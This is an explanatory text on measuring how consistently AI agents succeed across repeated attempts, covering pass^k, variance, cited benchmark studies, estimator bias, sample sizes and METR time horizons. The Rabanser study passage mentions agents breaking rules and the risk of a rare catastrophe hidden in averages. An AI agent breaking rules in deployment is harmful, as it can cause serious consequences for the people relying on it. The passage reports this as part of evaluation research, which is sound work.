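Pass^k records only whether each attempt succeeded. A fuller test of steadiness has to separate variation within an attempt from variation between attempts, so the tester scores every step, repeats every task under the same conditions and keeps all the scores. Suppose an agent attempts one task three times and a judge scores each step from 0 to 10:

| Attempt | Step scores | Mean | Variance within the attempt |
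| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8, 8, 7, 9 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9, 2, 9, 8 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |

A useful report on this agent has five numbers. The overall mean is 6, the worst step scored 2 and the worst attempt averaged 3. The average variance within an attempt is 3, and the variance of the three attempt means is 4.7. The worst step was a single lapse in attempt 2, which was otherwise good, while the worst attempt, attempt 3, was poor throughout. If the three attempts are a sample of how the agent usually behaves, the tester should divide by two instead of three when calculating the variance of the means, which gives 7.

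The tester should calculate both kinds of spread for each task before averaging over tasks. Otherwise the gap between easy and hard tasks looks like unsteadiness. The model that always solves one task and never the other has a variance of 0.25 if the tester pools all its results, even though its result on each task never changes.

The worst score should come from a fixed number of attempts, because it can only fall or stay the same as the tester adds more. With enough attempts, the mean of the worst tenth of scores is more stable.

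### What repeated tests of agents have found

Agents that can do a task often fail when they repeat it. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) used OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, to study agents that operate a computer through its screen. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore solved about 42% of the tasks on some attempts but not others.

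Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found a similar gap in programming. They tested three models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with two different *scaffolds*, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. They ran the full set ten times for each of 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Two of the results, in per cent, were:

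| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4 | 52.9 | 15.5 |
| Devstral 2 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 49.1 |

These figures also show why an average success rate is not enough to calculate pass^k. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving every problem, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. The actual figures are much closer together because the model nearly always solves some problems and never solves others. For the same reason, Devstral 2's pass^5 is 49.1% rather than the 10% its average would suggest.

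#### Sources of the variation

Repeated runs may give different results because the model chooses words partly at random. Developers can turn this randomness off by setting the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice is, to 0. Bjarnason and colleagues found that results still varied between runs at that setting. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. These small differences can change a word, and one changed word can alter everything after it.

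In one example, two attempts at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling, were identical for the first 93 tokens. One then searched a single file, put its correction in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Temperature 0 can also make an agent perform worse. DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4% on one scaffold.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried a stricter form of determinism that also removes the effect of how calculations are grouped. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a third. Cosmetic changes to the screen lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%, so an agent that behaves consistently under identical conditions may still vary in ordinary use.

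Clearer instructions helped more consistently. The researchers rewrote each task to state what would count as success, and pass^3 rose for all three of the large models:

| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Retries with specific feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 63.4% |

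In the last column, a simulated user told the agent what it had got wrong and let it try again up to five times. Real users may not be able to give such help, because the clarifications and the feedback drew on the program that graded the tasks. Some of the gain reflects greater ability rather than steadiness. GPT-5's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1% with clarified instructions, and that alone would raise pass^3.

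To check whether the changes were more than luck, the researchers compared results task by task. One test, McNemar's, counts the tasks that an agent starts to solve every time (b) and those that it no longer solves every time (c), then calculates (b − c)²/(b + c). With 30 gains and 10 losses, the result is 10, well above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. With 130 gains and 110 losses, the net gain is still 20, but the result is only 1.7. So many changes in both directions suggest mostly noise.

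#### Whether newer models are steadier

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It tested them on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulated airline help desk. It left out the help desk's other 24 tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

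They ran each task five times and then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats. From the results they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency: whether the agent gets the same outcomes, takes the same actions in the same order and uses similar amounts of time and money;
- robustness: whether it still succeeds after those changes;
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success;
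- safety: how often it breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are.

The measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over the tasks, where p̂ is the share of successful attempts at a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. This keeps consistency separate from ability, so an agent that fails everything gets a perfect score. With five attempts per task, the measure also tends to overstate consistency. An agent with an even chance of success on every task can't succeed exactly two and a half times, and its average score would be 0.2 instead of 0.

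Over the two years, accuracy improved much faster than overall reliability, which rose moderately on the help desk and barely at all on GAIA. Agents chose similar kinds of action from one attempt to the next but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions.

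Recent models did break fewer rules, and their confidence matched their success rates better. On GAIA, however, they got no better at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and some got worse.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but leave safety out. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look good on average, so they recommend treating safety as a separate requirement. None of their twelve measures tracks how quality varies within an attempt, so a designer who cares about that would have to add one. They used only one scaffold for each set of tasks, so the results may depend on that choice.

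### How many attempts are enough

Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts at a task. Two common calculations give very different values for pass^8:

- Raise the observed rate to the eighth power: 0.8⁸ = 16.8%.
- Count the groups of eight that contain only successes. The ten attempts form 45 such groups, and only one of them consists entirely of successes, so the estimate is 1/45 = 2.2%.

The second calculation is the *unbiased* estimate, which means that it would be correct on average if someone repeated the whole test many times. If the agent's true success rate is 0.8, the possible results are:

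| Successes in ten attempts | Probability | Unbiased estimate | Observed rate to the eighth power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |

The unbiased estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 16.8%, the true value. Most of that average comes from the occasional perfect score, so the estimate from any one test is usually far off. The simpler calculation is right after 8 successes if the true rate is 0.8, but it averages about 29% because it overestimates after lucky results by more than it underestimates after unlucky ones.

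If a model succeeds in eight of ten attempts at a task, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.44 to 0.97. The corresponding range for pass^8, the probability that eight attempts all succeed, is 0.2% to 82%. Estimating pass^8 to within about 5 percentage points would take roughly 700 attempts. Showing with 95% confidence that pass^8 is at least 90% would take 228 attempts with no failures.

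Averaging over many tasks takes far fewer attempts per task than estimating a single task, because the errors of the unbiased estimate partly cancel across 500 tasks. The upward bias of the simpler calculation doesn't cancel, so Bjarnason and colleagues use the unbiased estimate for both pass@k and pass^k.

They also calculated how many times a tester should run the whole benchmark. Ten runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from best to worst, depending on the configuration. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference needs:

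| True difference between two agents | Runs of the full benchmark for each agent |
| --- | --- |
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |

A two-point gain from one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence of improvement. More runs can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks. They show more precisely how an agent does on those 500 software problems, but its results on other problems could still differ.

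### The effect of the success bar

The required success rate can change how capable a system appears. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, based on how long skilled people take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50% success rate, but about 3 hours for 80%. The 50% figure is a lower limit because METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons.

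A constant risk of failure would produce a smaller drop. If an agent were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute and had a 50% chance of getting through 16 hours, it would have an 80% chance of getting through about 5 hours. The actual figure of 3 hours suggests that some fairly short tasks are difficult for reasons other than their length.

Requiring a success rate above 80% shortens the horizon much further. METR's estimates assume that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task's length doubles. A curve of that kind through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80% gives a horizon of about half an hour at 95% and about 4 minutes at 99%. Both figures are rough extrapolations, and they would be shorter if the 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours.

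A horizon at 80% is an average over tasks, so a user can't tell from it how often the model would repeat a success. The model might complete four out of five tasks of that length every time and always fail the fifth, in which case pass^8 would be 80%. If it had an 80% chance of completing each task, pass^8 would be about 17%.
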